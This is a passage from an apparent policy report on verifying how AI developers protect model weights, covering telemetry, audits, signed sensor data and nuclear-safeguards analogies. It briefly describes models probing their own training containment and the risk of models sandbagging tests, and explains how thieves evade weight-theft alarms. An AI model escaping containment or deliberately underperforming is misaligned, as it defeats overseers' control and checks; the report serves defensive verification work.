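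A developer can look for copies of the weights by their hash, a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a scanner can check every disk for files whose hashes match those of known weights and raise an alarm when it finds one in an unlisted place. A scanner running on the test server would find the forgotten copy there. But changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so the scanner would miss an altered copy. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 also changes the hash and shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, often with little loss in the model's ability. To catch altered copies, the scanner would need to look for any very large file that nobody can explain, and a thief could still evade that search by splitting the file into pieces.

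Even an honest developer's inventory of model copies would be long. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models, including checkpoints (saved stages of training), internal research models, versions for particular customers, and weights in data centers that customers control. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 of them if nobody deletes any. An alarm for every new copy would be useless, so the program should raise one only when a copy appears outside approved machines.

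### Outbound data and bypassed approvals

A thief can disguise a file more easily than he can hide how much data he is moving. A sensor outside the weight store can keep a running total of the bytes sent to each destination, and the developer can set the alarm at a small fraction of the size of the smallest useful copy. If a thief can shrink a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes, an alarm set at 5 percent of that would go off at 12.5 gigabytes. A thief sending 11 gigabytes a day to one destination would set it off on the second day. If he split the copy evenly among 25 destinations, each would receive only 10 gigabytes, so the program also needs a limit on the total sent to all destinations.

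Such a limit hardly works for machines that serve customers. A service that sends a billion four-kilobyte answers a day sends out four terabytes, and 11 gigabytes is less than 0.3 percent of that. The sensor also misses a disk that someone carries out, and distillation, because the answers a rival uses for training look like any other customer's. A smaller file leaves less time to respond. At 10 megabits per second, a thief needs 2.3 days to copy 250 gigabytes and 9.3 days to copy the full terabyte.

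When someone uses an emergency route to bypass an approval, the program records who did it and how long it took someone to approve or reverse the change. It might raise an alarm if a bypass is unresolved after 24 hours. The number of bypasses is hard to interpret, because five in a month may mean that engineers are careless or that they record their shortcuts honestly, and zero may mean that they have found a route that leaves no record. The program can also record how long a manager spent on each approval request, since a manager who approves forty in two minutes probably didn't read them.

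### Old flaws and missing logs

The measured age of a flaw depends on when counting starts. Suppose a software maker releases a fix on June 1, a company's monthly scan finds the flaw on July 1, and the company installs the fix on July 3. The flaw's age at installation is two days if counted from detection and 32 days if counted from the fix's release. Counting from detection means a company can appear to fix flaws faster by scanning less often.

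Averages can also mislead. A company that fixes 99 flaws in one day each and leaves another open for 200 days has an average of about three days, but a thief needs only the one still open. A better measure would be the age of the oldest unfixed serious flaw on any machine that can reach the weights, with an alarm when that age passes the deadline for a fix. This would still miss flaws that nobody has found and flaws that everyone considers harmless, as everyone did the PHP bugs until 2026.

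Gaps in logging limit how far anyone can rely on the other five measures. The program keeps a list of machines that should be sending records and raises an alarm when one stops sending them for more than a few minutes, or when a number is missing from the sequence of records. The longest single gap is more useful to know than the percentage of time covered, because a machine with logs for 99.9 percent of the year could have none for 8.8 hours in a row, long enough to copy almost four terabytes at 1 gigabit per second.

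This measure misses machines that aren't on the list, equipment that can't run monitoring software, and events the log isn't set to record. An intruder who controls a machine may also make it send false records on time. Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to test whether monitoring produces useful alerts and whether staff can respond to them.

### Turning a rule into a measurement

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, describes a process for setting limits such as 24 hours or 12.5 gigabytes. The audited company collects the requirements it must meet, from laws, standards, customers or its own policies. It translates each one into a measurement and a threshold that software can check. For example, "only approved people may read the weights" could become "every account with read access has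 two approvals on file." Interested parties approve the translation before monitoring starts, and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements.

After that, most of the work is automatic. Software gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds and reports the result. The next cycle shows whether the company has fixed earlier problems. A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as a security anomaly. The company can judge the results itself or make them available to an outside assessor. It can also give a certification body direct access to the evidence, which would allow what ETSI calls a "living certificate", one that software could renew or revoke as the evidence changes. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for judging it correctly.

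ETSI designed the process with the EU's AI Act in mind. The Act doesn't explicitly require continuous auditing, but ETSI thinks future European standards probably will. The specification's two worked examples are a customer support assistant that might leak personal data and a program that forecasts demand. The same steps could apply to model weights. But the company defines the scope, so it could leave out a research cluster as easily as it could in a SOC 2 report.

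### How much an outsider would see

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long auditors work, what they can see and how much they must take on trust. The cost figures are very rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, mostly through its API, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
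| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Key systems, samples of logs, extensive documents, staff from several teams | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff, with extensive continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, through several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

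An AAL-1 audit would reveal little about the safety of unreleased weights, because auditors mostly examine one system from the outside. AAL-2 includes a little continuous monitoring, mainly to confirm that the company deploys the same models the auditors examined. At AAL-3, auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and the certificate automatically becomes invalid when something important changes.

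AAL-3 still assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They suggest verifying cooperation between the United States and China may eventually need AAL-4. At that level, auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, pay whistleblowers who reveal theft or hidden computing power, and attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. In January 2026, they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

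Outsiders would learn less under the three regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch. The strictest, SAFE-AI, is a law that would set requirements by how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Developers using more than 10^26 operations would undergo regular audits and government penetration tests. Those using between 10^23 and 10^26 would be audited yearly, and those using less than 10^23 would certify themselves. All covered developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and send the regulator the results of regular network scans. They would also report quarterly on lesser events, such as attempted break-ins, and on how long they took to detect and respond to them.

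Under SecureAI, the version for suppliers to the US government, an authorization might last two years, and the developer would need a reassessment after a major model update. Under FASSO, the third regime, an industry consortium uses the same checks as SecureAI (incident reports, regular scans and outside audits) and publishes the status of each certified model. Developers join voluntarily, and the consortium's main sanctions are to withdraw the certificate and announce why.

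None of these regimes would give an outsider an hourly view of the six measures. The 72-hour deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders were inside the network for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed, so a regulator would typically hear about such a case about 125 days after the intrusion began. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would reduce that to about 123 days. The quarterly figures on detection times might help more, because they could reveal a developer's slow detection before a serious theft.

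### What the law requires

Existing rules require less. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer states which attackers it aims to keep out and protects its models accordingly. It reports these measures to the EU's AI Office when it releases a model and, for its most capable models, generally updates the report at least every six months. It normally has five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights.

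The Code also requires developers to make the board or a similar body responsible for assurance about how the company manages the most serious risks. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets companies decide who does the work, so a developer can use its own staff.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law counts the theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft might not have to report it to California until someone was hurt.

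Neither set of rules requires developers to continuously send security data to outsiders. OpenAI has called for stronger rules, asking governments to require developers to secure their systems and to support independent assessments.

### What OpenAI checks for itself

A developer's internal checks can be much faster than anything it shows outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test whether they can escape the isolated environment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds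 of an order.

A thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model. But the 35 seconds start when someone orders the halt, so if nobody notices the theft for an hour, the speed of the halt makes almost no difference. OpenAI built the mechanism to stop a misbehaving model, and stopping the model's output wouldn't necessarily stop a person who is copying its files from storage.

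The continual tests are more informative than logs alone because a model is actively trying to break the barrier. They also avoid some of the problems of constant mock attacks on a live service, since a training environment has no customers to disturb. However, a failed escape is evidence only that the barrier can stop attackers about as capable as the model, and only if the model tried its best. Brundage and colleagues warn that models may sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests.

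OpenAI's managers can use these checks to run the company, but outsiders have only its description of them. An assessor could test that description by picking research jobs at random, ordering them halted and timing how long they take to stop. A regulator could also ask for a monthly count of containment tests and failures. Either would provide some assurance without OpenAI revealing how the barrier works.

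### When a number becomes a target

Once a number determines whether a company keeps its certificate, staff have a reason to improve the number instead of security. The eleven engineers could share one account, which would cut the number of approved readers from twelve to two but make security worse, because the logs would no longer show which engineer had opened a file. A second measure can make such tricks harder, such as flagging an account that someone uses from several machines at once. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to test systems without the company watching, which would make it harder to prepare for a known test.

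Measures can also be wrong without anyone cheating. A program that overlooks the 200 engineers with indirect access will wrongly report twelve readers every hour for a year. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that someone independent must examine the measures, thresholds and software before anyone relies on the results. Checking them with more software isn't enough, because someone would have to check that software too. Brown runs a company that sells such audits, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but ETSI's process also requires people to approve the method before monitoring begins. Auditing the monitoring system should be easier than repeatedly auditing everything it monitors, because the system is smaller and changes less often.

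Monitoring data can show how many repairs were late, but it misses some things that matter for security. For example, an interviewer might learn that engineers are afraid to report mistakes or that a manager overrules the security team whenever a release is near.

Gomez and colleagues give two examples that suggest why a company needs both kinds of check. Before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents, but it left known flaws unfixed and attackers used them. A feed showing how long each known flaw had gone unfixed could have exposed this. Boeing's 737 MAX program also had documented procedures, but audits of how people worked found that staff systematically failed to follow them. An automated check of the documents would probably have found nothing wrong.

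Gomez and colleagues divide the work much as Brundage and colleagues do, with continuous auditing mainly for technical controls such as access and logging, and annual audits for governance. Collecting evidence automatically would also spare staff from repeatedly gathering it for auditors. But the company would need specialists to maintain the system and would have to protect a large store of sensitive data.

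Combining periodic certification with continuous monitoring requires a rule for which changes suspend a certificate. Brundage and colleagues would let a certificate lapse when the company changes something important, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on what counts as important. If every major release suspended the certificate, and a rapid review took six weeks, a developer with a release every 110 days would be without a valid certificate 38 percent of the time. For model weights, a narrower trigger would make more sense. A new release need not suspend the certificate if the same people can read the weights, the copies are on approved machines and there is no new route out of the building. The auditor should return when the company adds a data center or lets a new group read the weights, even if it has released nothing.

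## Whether a verifier can trust data from the host's systems

The developer owns the machines that produce all of these measurements, as well as the building and the network, and it usually chose the sensors. A rival state has to consider that the developer might falsify the data, possibly with help from the host's government.

Someone who wants the data to look better can change what a sensor measures, change the sensor itself, or change the record on its way to the verifier. Cryptography protects the record in transit very well, but it does almost nothing to stop someone from changing what the sensor measures.

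### Five properties of a record

Suppose a meter counts the data leaving the machines that store the weights and sends the verifier a total every hour. Before relying on a total, the verifier needs to know that it is authentic (it came from that meter), unaltered, complete (no records are missing), fresh, and taken from the real system. The verifier needs a separate technique to check each property.

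A digital signature can show that a record is authentic. The meter holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each record. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't use that key to produce one. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key, so a host that copied the key out of the meter could sign false records. The meter should therefore generate its own key, inside a case that erases the key when someone opens it. Simpler schemes, in which both sides share one secret key, work badly between rivals because the verifier could forge a record that incriminates the host, and the host could plausibly call a real record a forgery.

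A signature also reveals changes to a single record, because the altered record no longer matches the signature. To protect the whole series, the meter can chain the records with hashes, short numbers that identify a file's contents. The hash of record *n* is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*), where *H* is the hash function, so changing record 500 changes its hash and every later one. A host with the private key could recompute the chain from record 500 onward, but the new hashes would not match any that the verifier already had for those records. If the verifier receives the newest hash every hour, the host can rewrite at most the last hour of records undetected.

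Sequence numbers help show that the series is complete, as they do for a developer's own logs. They don't reveal that a meter has stopped, so every minute or so the meter should also send a heartbeat, a short signed message that it is still running. Neither technique reveals an event that the meter never recorded.

The host could also set the meter's clock back a day and deliver every record a day late. The series would look perfect, but the verifier would always be a day behind. To prevent this, the verifier can send a random number at an unpredictable time and require the meter to include it in its next signed record. If that record arrives within two seconds, the meter must have signed it in that time. But a dishonest meter could attach the new number to an old reading, so the verifier still has to trust the meter about when it took the reading.

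### A valid signature on a false reading

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a thief plugs a second cable into the weight store, bypassing the meter, and starts copying a one-terabyte model over a 1-gigabit connection. The verifier receives the first four columns of this log.

| Record | Hour ending | Gigabytes reported | Signature | Gigabytes actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,101 | 02:00 | 0.2 | Valid | 0.2 |
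| 4,102 | 03:00 | 0.2 | Valid | 450 |
| 4,103 | 04:00 | 0.2 | Valid | 450 |
| 4,104 | 05:00 | 0.2 | Valid | 100 |

The log passes every cryptographic test. The signatures are valid, the hashes match, no number is missing, and the meter answers every challenge within a second. The meter also correctly measured the 0.2 gigabytes an hour that passed through it, but the signatures don't show how much data left the weight store in total.

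To confirm that the meter's reading reflects the real system, the verifier needs some control over the physical surroundings. It could install its own meter in a sealed case, seal every unused port, and point a camera at the racks. It could also send a random amount of data through the cable and check that the meter's total rises by that amount. This test would catch a meter that had stopped counting, but not a second cable that bypasses the meter.

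### From a fuel pond to Vienna

Nuclear inspectors probably have the most experience of running sensors on someone else's property. The IAEA installs cameras, seals and radiation detectors by agreement with each state, and these keep working between inspectors' visits. A camera might monitor a pond of used reactor fuel, for example.

The camera sits in a case designed to reveal tampering and has batteries for power failures. It takes pictures at a fixed interval, from one second to ten minutes or more. Storage areas need fewer pictures because moving heavy material takes a crane and a long time. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes three layers of cryptographic protection and a secure core inside the camera. The core holds both the image sensor and the secret keys, so a cheat can't simply swap the sensor and keep the keys.

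Containers near the pond may have electronic seals. One type sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fiber and records when the loop opens and for how long. Plant staff may open this seal when they need to, and inspectors later compare the openings with the work the plant declared. An older, non-electronic seal is a metal cap with unique markings inside, which the agency records before issuing the seal and checks again in Vienna after an inspector removes it.

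The data then leave the plant over unsecured networks, so the agency must check that they are authentic and may need to encrypt them, according to IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Connected plants send their data through an encrypted link to Vienna or a regional office. At other plants, the equipment stores the data until an inspector collects them.

The equipment also transmits data on its own condition, which helps technicians notice a failing device before it stops. The IAEA's cameras, seals and other monitoring systems were more than 99.9 percent available in the year to June 2025, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency calculates this from the number of failures divided by the number of times it used a system, so the figure doesn't measure the share of the year that the equipment covered.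 A camera that stopped working for a month could count as a single failure.

In Vienna, software picks out pictures that show movement, and inspectors check whether they fit the plant's normal and declared operations. They also compare the pictures with radiation readings, since a camera can show what made the radiation rise. A host that falsified one source would then have to falsify the other to match. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* reports that about one terabyte of data arrived each month in 2021, twice as much as three years earlier, and that inspectors often had to analyze data within 48 hours. The agency considered this analysis a bigger challenge than running the network. By mid-2025 it had authorized the use of machine learning to review pictures at seven facilities in Canada.

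Remote data save inspectors many trips, but inspectors still visit sites to service equipment, check seals and investigate anything unusual. In 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities through remote transmission and maintained 1,376 cameras. Its staff verified 26,000 seals and made 3,136 verification visits. The network has grown since then; for example, the agency has approved routine remote transmission at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

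The IAEA hasn't fully solved the problem of tampering. A detector often sends its signal along a cable to a cabinet of electronics, and a cheat could interfere at any point. For some cameras, the agency sends a test signal down the cable and looks for changes in the echo. In its plan for 2022–2023, the IAEA said its method of detecting tampering with the cabinets was obsolete and urgently needed replacing. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still asks member states for help in quickly detecting breaches of unattended equipment, although it doesn't list this among its 17 top priorities. A verifier of AI developers would start with much less experience than the IAEA has.

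Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* lists host states' hesitancy among the obstacles to expanding remote monitoring, along with data security and unreliable power and communications.

### What a verifier's own sensors could measure

A verifier's own sensors could measure some things at an AI developer much better than others. A sealed meter on each cable could count outbound data, and cameras could show who enters the room. The IAEA similarly puts cameras at every point nuclear material can pass through.

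But weights have no physical signature like the neutrons plutonium emits, which inspectors can detect whatever the host says. An encrypted copy of a model looks like any other encrypted data, so the meter can show that 450 gigabytes left in an hour but not what they were. The verifier then has to accept the developer's explanation or ask to see more.

Cameras and cable meters cannot measure the approvals on file, the age of unfixed flaws or the list of accounts that can read the weights, because this information exists only on the developer's computers. The verifier has to rely on the developer's software or on remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software a machine is running. The verifier can also send an inspector to check a few reported values against the machines. If the developer reported twelve accounts and the inspector finds thirteen, the verifier has reason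 to doubt the rest of the reported data. Matching values are evidence only for the day of the visit, since the developer could show an honest list that day and go back to a false one after the inspector leaves.

### The cameras in Iran

The IAEA controlled its sensors in Iran, but it depended on Iran for access to the recordings. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement with the agency, the equipment kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and inspectors couldn't view them. Iran said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and would otherwise erase them.

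In principle, an arrangement like this can preserve evidence. If a camera signs each picture as it takes it, the verifier can check the pictures months later and learn what happened, although too late to stop it. But somebody has to keep the recordings safe, because a signature can't recover a lost picture. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran removed the four cameras there. One had been destroyed, and when inspectors examined the remains that September, its storage medium was missing.

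In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed, along with other equipment installed under the deal. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants, and about 40 cameras that Iran had to allow under its basic safeguards agreement stayed in place. But the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that continuity of knowledge is an unbroken chain of verification over time, which ends when someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras. Some cameras went back up in 2023, but inspectors still couldn't know how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime, and Iran didn't let them see the new recordings.

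The gap widened after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Verification stopped when the attacks began (IAEA, 2026). In March 2026 the agency's director general told the board that Iran had since let inspectors into facilities the attacks hadn't affected, but had not otherwise provided the reports or access its agreement required (IAEA, 2026). He had insisted the year before that safeguards could not be suspended under any circumstances (IAEA, 2025). All verification inside the country stopped again in February 2026, he said that June (IAEA, 2026). By then, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for nearly a year. A resolution before the board quotes the agency as calling this a matter of "proliferation concern" and of compliance (IAEA, 2026).

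### The silent stations

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests, said three seismic stations and one infrasound station had recorded an event at the time of the explosion.

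The network also has stations that filter air for radioactive particles, which can reveal what kind of nuclear material was involved. Two of these in Russia, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on August 10. Two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, said the operators of the first two had reported communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said sending the data was voluntary. The treaty has never entered into force, so Russia had a better legal case for not sharing data than Iran did.

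By August 20, Dubna and Bilibino were sending data again and filling in the missing days. Stored data can be as reliable as live data if the station signed each record immediately and the host couldn't change what the station measured. But such a delay would have given a host time to look at the readings before deciding whether to release them.

### What a verifier may infer from silence

A lost data feed is stronger evidence of cheating when the equipment rarely fails by accident. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the host is cheating today, and that a cheating host would cut the feed half the time. If an honest host's feed fails one day in a thousand, a day without data raises the chance of cheating to about 96 percent. If an honest host's feed fails one day in twenty, the chance rises only to about 34 percent. This is one reason a verifier should spend money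 on batteries and spare connections, which make accidental outages less common.

Several sensors going down together can be more suspicious than one going down alone, but only if their accidental failures are independent. Russia hosts eight of the CTBTO's particle stations. If each were down one day in twenty, independently of the others, four or more would be down together about one day in 2,700. If the stations shared a network or a maintenance contractor, one ordinary fault could take down four at once. The verifier should find out what its sensors share before an outage happens.

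Even if a verifier knows that the host cut off data deliberately, it may not know why. Russia could have wanted to conceal details of a secret weapon without having tested a nuclear bomb. An AI developer might cut a feed to hide an embarrassing but harmless lapse, or because it had found an intruder reading it.

Without reports and access, the IAEA (2026) could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, which is different from concluding that Iran had diverted some. A verifier of AI developers could take the same position and stop vouching for the weights as soon as the feed stopped, without accusing anyone. It would also need a way to find out more, such as a right to visit if the feed did not resume within an agreed time.

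The limit would have to be short, because a thief with a fast connection could copy a terabyte if the feed failed for an afternoon. The verifier would also have fewer alternatives than nuclear inspectors do. Georgia Tech notes that other countries could still use satellite pictures, seismic data and traces of radioactive gas after North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009. These methods would not show that someone had copied a file.

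### Bad data from willing parties

Data can also be wrong when everyone involved wants them to be accurate. CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program provides civilian US agencies with monitoring tools and collects the results on a shared dashboard. These agencies and CISA work for the same government and have little reason to deceive each other.

GAO examined the program at three agencies in 2020: the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three had installed the tools, but none could accurately count the hardware on its network. This was partly because the contractors who installed the tools had not always given each device a unique identifier. The agencies also did not consistently compare their machines' settings with the federal benchmarks. They still reported that the tools helped them know more about their networks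 than before.

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had similar trouble with its own monitoring. Its inspector general reported in 2021 that the department had spent more than $180 million on the program since 2013, but that as of March 2020 its internal dashboard held less than half of the required data on its equipment. The auditors also found security flaws in the servers and databases that ran the monitoring. An intruder might have used these flaws to change the data or learn which other machines were vulnerable.

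A developer can look more secure than it is if its monitoring tools miss some of its machines, even if every record they produce is authentic, unaltered and fresh. Suppose it has 1,000 machines, but its tools cover only 600, of which 590 have the latest fixes. The dashboard would show that 98 percent of machines are up to date, but the true figure could be anywhere from 59 to 99 percent.

These audits are several years old and the agencies may have improved, but the audits still suggest that a verifier should expect many errors at first, even from an honest developer. If a feed produces 200 unexplained discrepancies a month, a dishonest developer can easily pass off one more as a mistake. The two sides could run the system for several months before discrepancies carry any consequences, so that they can fix common errors and learn how often the rest occur. A dishonest developer could also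 use those months to produce errors on purpose, so the verifier should insist on fixes rather than accept a high error rate as normal.

### Signatures that stop being safe

Even a sound signature scheme may become insecure while the equipment that uses it is still in service. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit number from a public challenge. RSA, a common signature scheme, is secure only if such numbers are hard to factor. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Anyone who breaks a meter's key can sign false readings without touching the meter. Modern systems use longer keys, but a sensor in a sealed case may stay in service for many years.

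Secret discoveries are harder to plan for. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and that the weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat to the public. But a rival state relying on signed data from an American developer couldn't easily tell whether the weaknesses affected the developer's signatures, so it would have to consider that the host might know how to forge them.

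One protection is to sign every record twice, using schemes that depend on different mathematical problems, and accept a record only if both signatures are valid, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. The host and the verifier could each choose one of the schemes.

The sensors also need a safe way to switch to new schemes. The IAEA says it already updates its cameras' built-in software when its system of keys changes. Older hardware may need replacing, which takes longer. By mid-2025 the agency had installed its newest electronic seal at only eight facilities in four states. An update can also be used for an attack, because whoever controls it can change what the sensor reports. Both sides should therefore be able to examine an update before the sensor accepts it, and the sensor should require signatures from both.

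Old records need protection as well. If someone breaks a signature scheme in 2030, they can forge a record dated 2027. The verifier can guard against this by signing its whole archive again under a new scheme while the old one is still safe, which shows that the records existed before anyone could forge them. It can't protect secrecy this way, because a third party that has stored a copy of the encrypted feed can read every record in the copy if it later breaks the encryption.

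## What security telemetry reveals and how less could be shared

Even authentic security data can endanger the host, because the verifier can use them to plan a theft. If an AI developer tells a rival state which of its servers are unpatched, the rival's hackers might break into them within hours. A missile count is much safer to share. A rival that learns a state has 400 missiles can't use the number to steal one or stop it from launching. A treaty may also disclose where the missiles are, which helps an attacker more, but satellites can find most silos anyway.

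### What each record is worth to a thief

A list of unfixed flaws lets an honest verifier judge whether the developer finds problems and repairs them on time. It also shows an attacker how to get in and roughly how long each flaw will stay open. Under FedRAMP's Class C targets, that could be from 2 days for the worst flaws to 192 days for some minor ones. An attacker can also learn from what the list omits. Suppose the rival's intelligence service knows of a secret flaw in a brand of firewall. If the developer's list includes other flaws in that firewall but not this one, the service learns that the developer uses the firewall and hasn't found the flaw.

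A network map shows which machines connect to which. A verifier needs one to check that the monitoring covers every copy of the weights and every route out. The reviewers of Microsoft's GCC High struggled for years because they lacked good diagrams of this kind. The map can also save an attacker weeks of careful exploration, during which he might have been caught. A developer can fix a flaw in days but may keep the same network layout for years, so sending the map six months late hardly reduces the risk.

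Access logs record who opened the weight files and when. A verifier can compare them with the approvals on file, but a spy can use them to identify the few engineers worth bribing, threatening or impersonating, and to learn their working hours so that the spy's own logins look normal. Replacing names with random codes gives only modest protection. If the spy knows that an engineer spoke at a conference from May 3 to May 6, they can look for a code with no activity on those days.

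Outbound traffic volumes reveal the least about how to break in, but a thief can use them to learn how much data normally leaves, and so how much extra he could send without standing out. A live feed can also help him test a route. If he sends 50 gigabytes through a forgotten cable and the reported total doesn't change, he knows the cable bypasses the meter.

### Telling the thief whether anyone noticed

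Alerts are the hardest case. A verifier wants them more than almost any other telemetry because they're the best sign that the developer's defenses work and the earliest warning of a theft, but they would also show a thief whether anyone has noticed him.

Suppose the developer's alarm goes off when a machine sends out 12.5 gigabytes in a day, and a thief who can read the alert feed doesn't know the limit. He sends 50 gigabytes of junk from a hijacked machine he doesn't mind losing, and an alert appears. He tries 25 gigabytes from another machine and sees a second alert. At 12 gigabytes he sees none. At that daily rate, he can copy a 250-gigabyte version of the model in three weeks without setting off that alarm. Without the feed, he would have to guess whether he had gone unnoticed or the security team was quietly watching him to find his other routes.

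Delaying alert reports helps less than one might expect. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median intruder went undetected for 122 days. If the developer reported each day's alerts 90 days late, more than half of such intruders would still be inside when they learned that their entry had gone unnoticed. A monthly count of alerts has the same weakness, because an intruder could infer from a count of zero that they had not been detected.

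### What FedRAMP withholds from friends

FedRAMP limits what cloud providers tell the US agencies that use their services, even though those agencies have an interest in keeping the services secure. Under its December 2025 rules, providers reported each flaw's timing and likely harm under an internal tracking number, but didn't have to name the affected machine or software. The current rules also forbid providers to "irresponsibly disclose" sensitive information in quarterly summaries if doing so would probably harm the service.

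FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* includes a draft definition of "responsibly" under which providers should avoid broadcasting details that might help adversaries, disclosing flaws before fully fixing them, or giving overly specific technical information.

These limits aren't absolute, and when FedRAMP reviews or investigates a flaw, it may demand details that would probably lead to exploitation. Agencies have less freedom to ask. A May 2026 preview of the rules told them not to request extra information about flaws unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need, and to notify FedRAMP of any such request. The preview connects this restriction to a legal presumption that the standard material is adequate, so secrecy may not have been the main reason for it. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) also allows a provider to refuse an agency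 access to its certification data, but requires the provider to report the refusal within five business days.

Agencies get a lot of detail after a serious incident. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* gives Class C providers one hour to send a first report on the worst incidents. That report includes when the incident began and how the provider detected it. Later reports add the root cause and indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file names or network addresses that reveal an intrusion. An agency needs this information to protect its own data. But if a rival state was behind the intrusion and obtained the reports, it would learn which sensor caught the intrusion and which traces to avoid next time.

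If friendly agencies normally get only coarse descriptions of open flaws, a developer can hardly be expected to give a rival more. The rival would have to accept less detail or find ways to gain more confidence from it.

### Coarse and late summaries

The simplest way to share less is to send totals. A developer might report each quarter that it found 40 serious flaws, repaired 37 on time and repaired three late. Cloud providers already send agencies similar summaries, so the method is mature. But the totals prove nothing on their own. They give the verifier a signed claim to use against the developer if other evidence later contradicts it.

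Totals can reveal details when they are shared too often. Suppose CISA adds a flaw in a popular remote-access product to its public catalog on a Tuesday. The same day, the developer's daily count of serious unfixed flaws rises from three to four, and on Friday it falls back to three. A rival who sees these counts can guess that the developer uses the product and took three days to fix the flaw. A change like this would be much harder to spot in a quarterly total.

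A delayed report should arrive after the flaw is repaired, and a fixed delay doesn't guarantee that. Ninety days is longer than any of FedRAMP's Class C targets for the two highest ratings, but the target for some N3 flaws is 128 days. It would be safer to count the delay from the day the developer closes the flaw. Because a developer could then hide an embarrassing flaw by never closing it, the developer should also report how many flaws have been open for more than, say, 192 days, without describing them.

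### A yes or a no

A developer can reveal even less by answering a fixed question, such as whether every serious flaw on machines that can access the weights was fixed before its deadline this quarter. The answer is a single bit, which the developer only needs to sign and send.

The two sides should write the questions, including their thresholds, into the agreement so that the verifier cannot change them later. A verifier that can keep choosing new thresholds needs only seven yes-or-no answers to find any whole number from 0 to 127.

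Bad answers also reveal more than good ones. A developer that admits today that its repairs are late tells the rival when to attack. Withholding only the bad answers wouldn't solve this, because the rival would soon learn that a missing answer was a bad one, so the developer would have to delay every answer by the same amount.

The bigger weakness is that the verifier still has to trust the developer's answer. Most of the remaining methods are meant to make a short answer more believable without revealing the records behind it.

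### Sealing a log and opening it later

One way to share less is for the developer to send the verifier only a hash of each day's log, called a commitment, and let the verifier check some of the log later. Like the hashes of the meter's records, the commitment stops the developer from rewriting the log after sending it.

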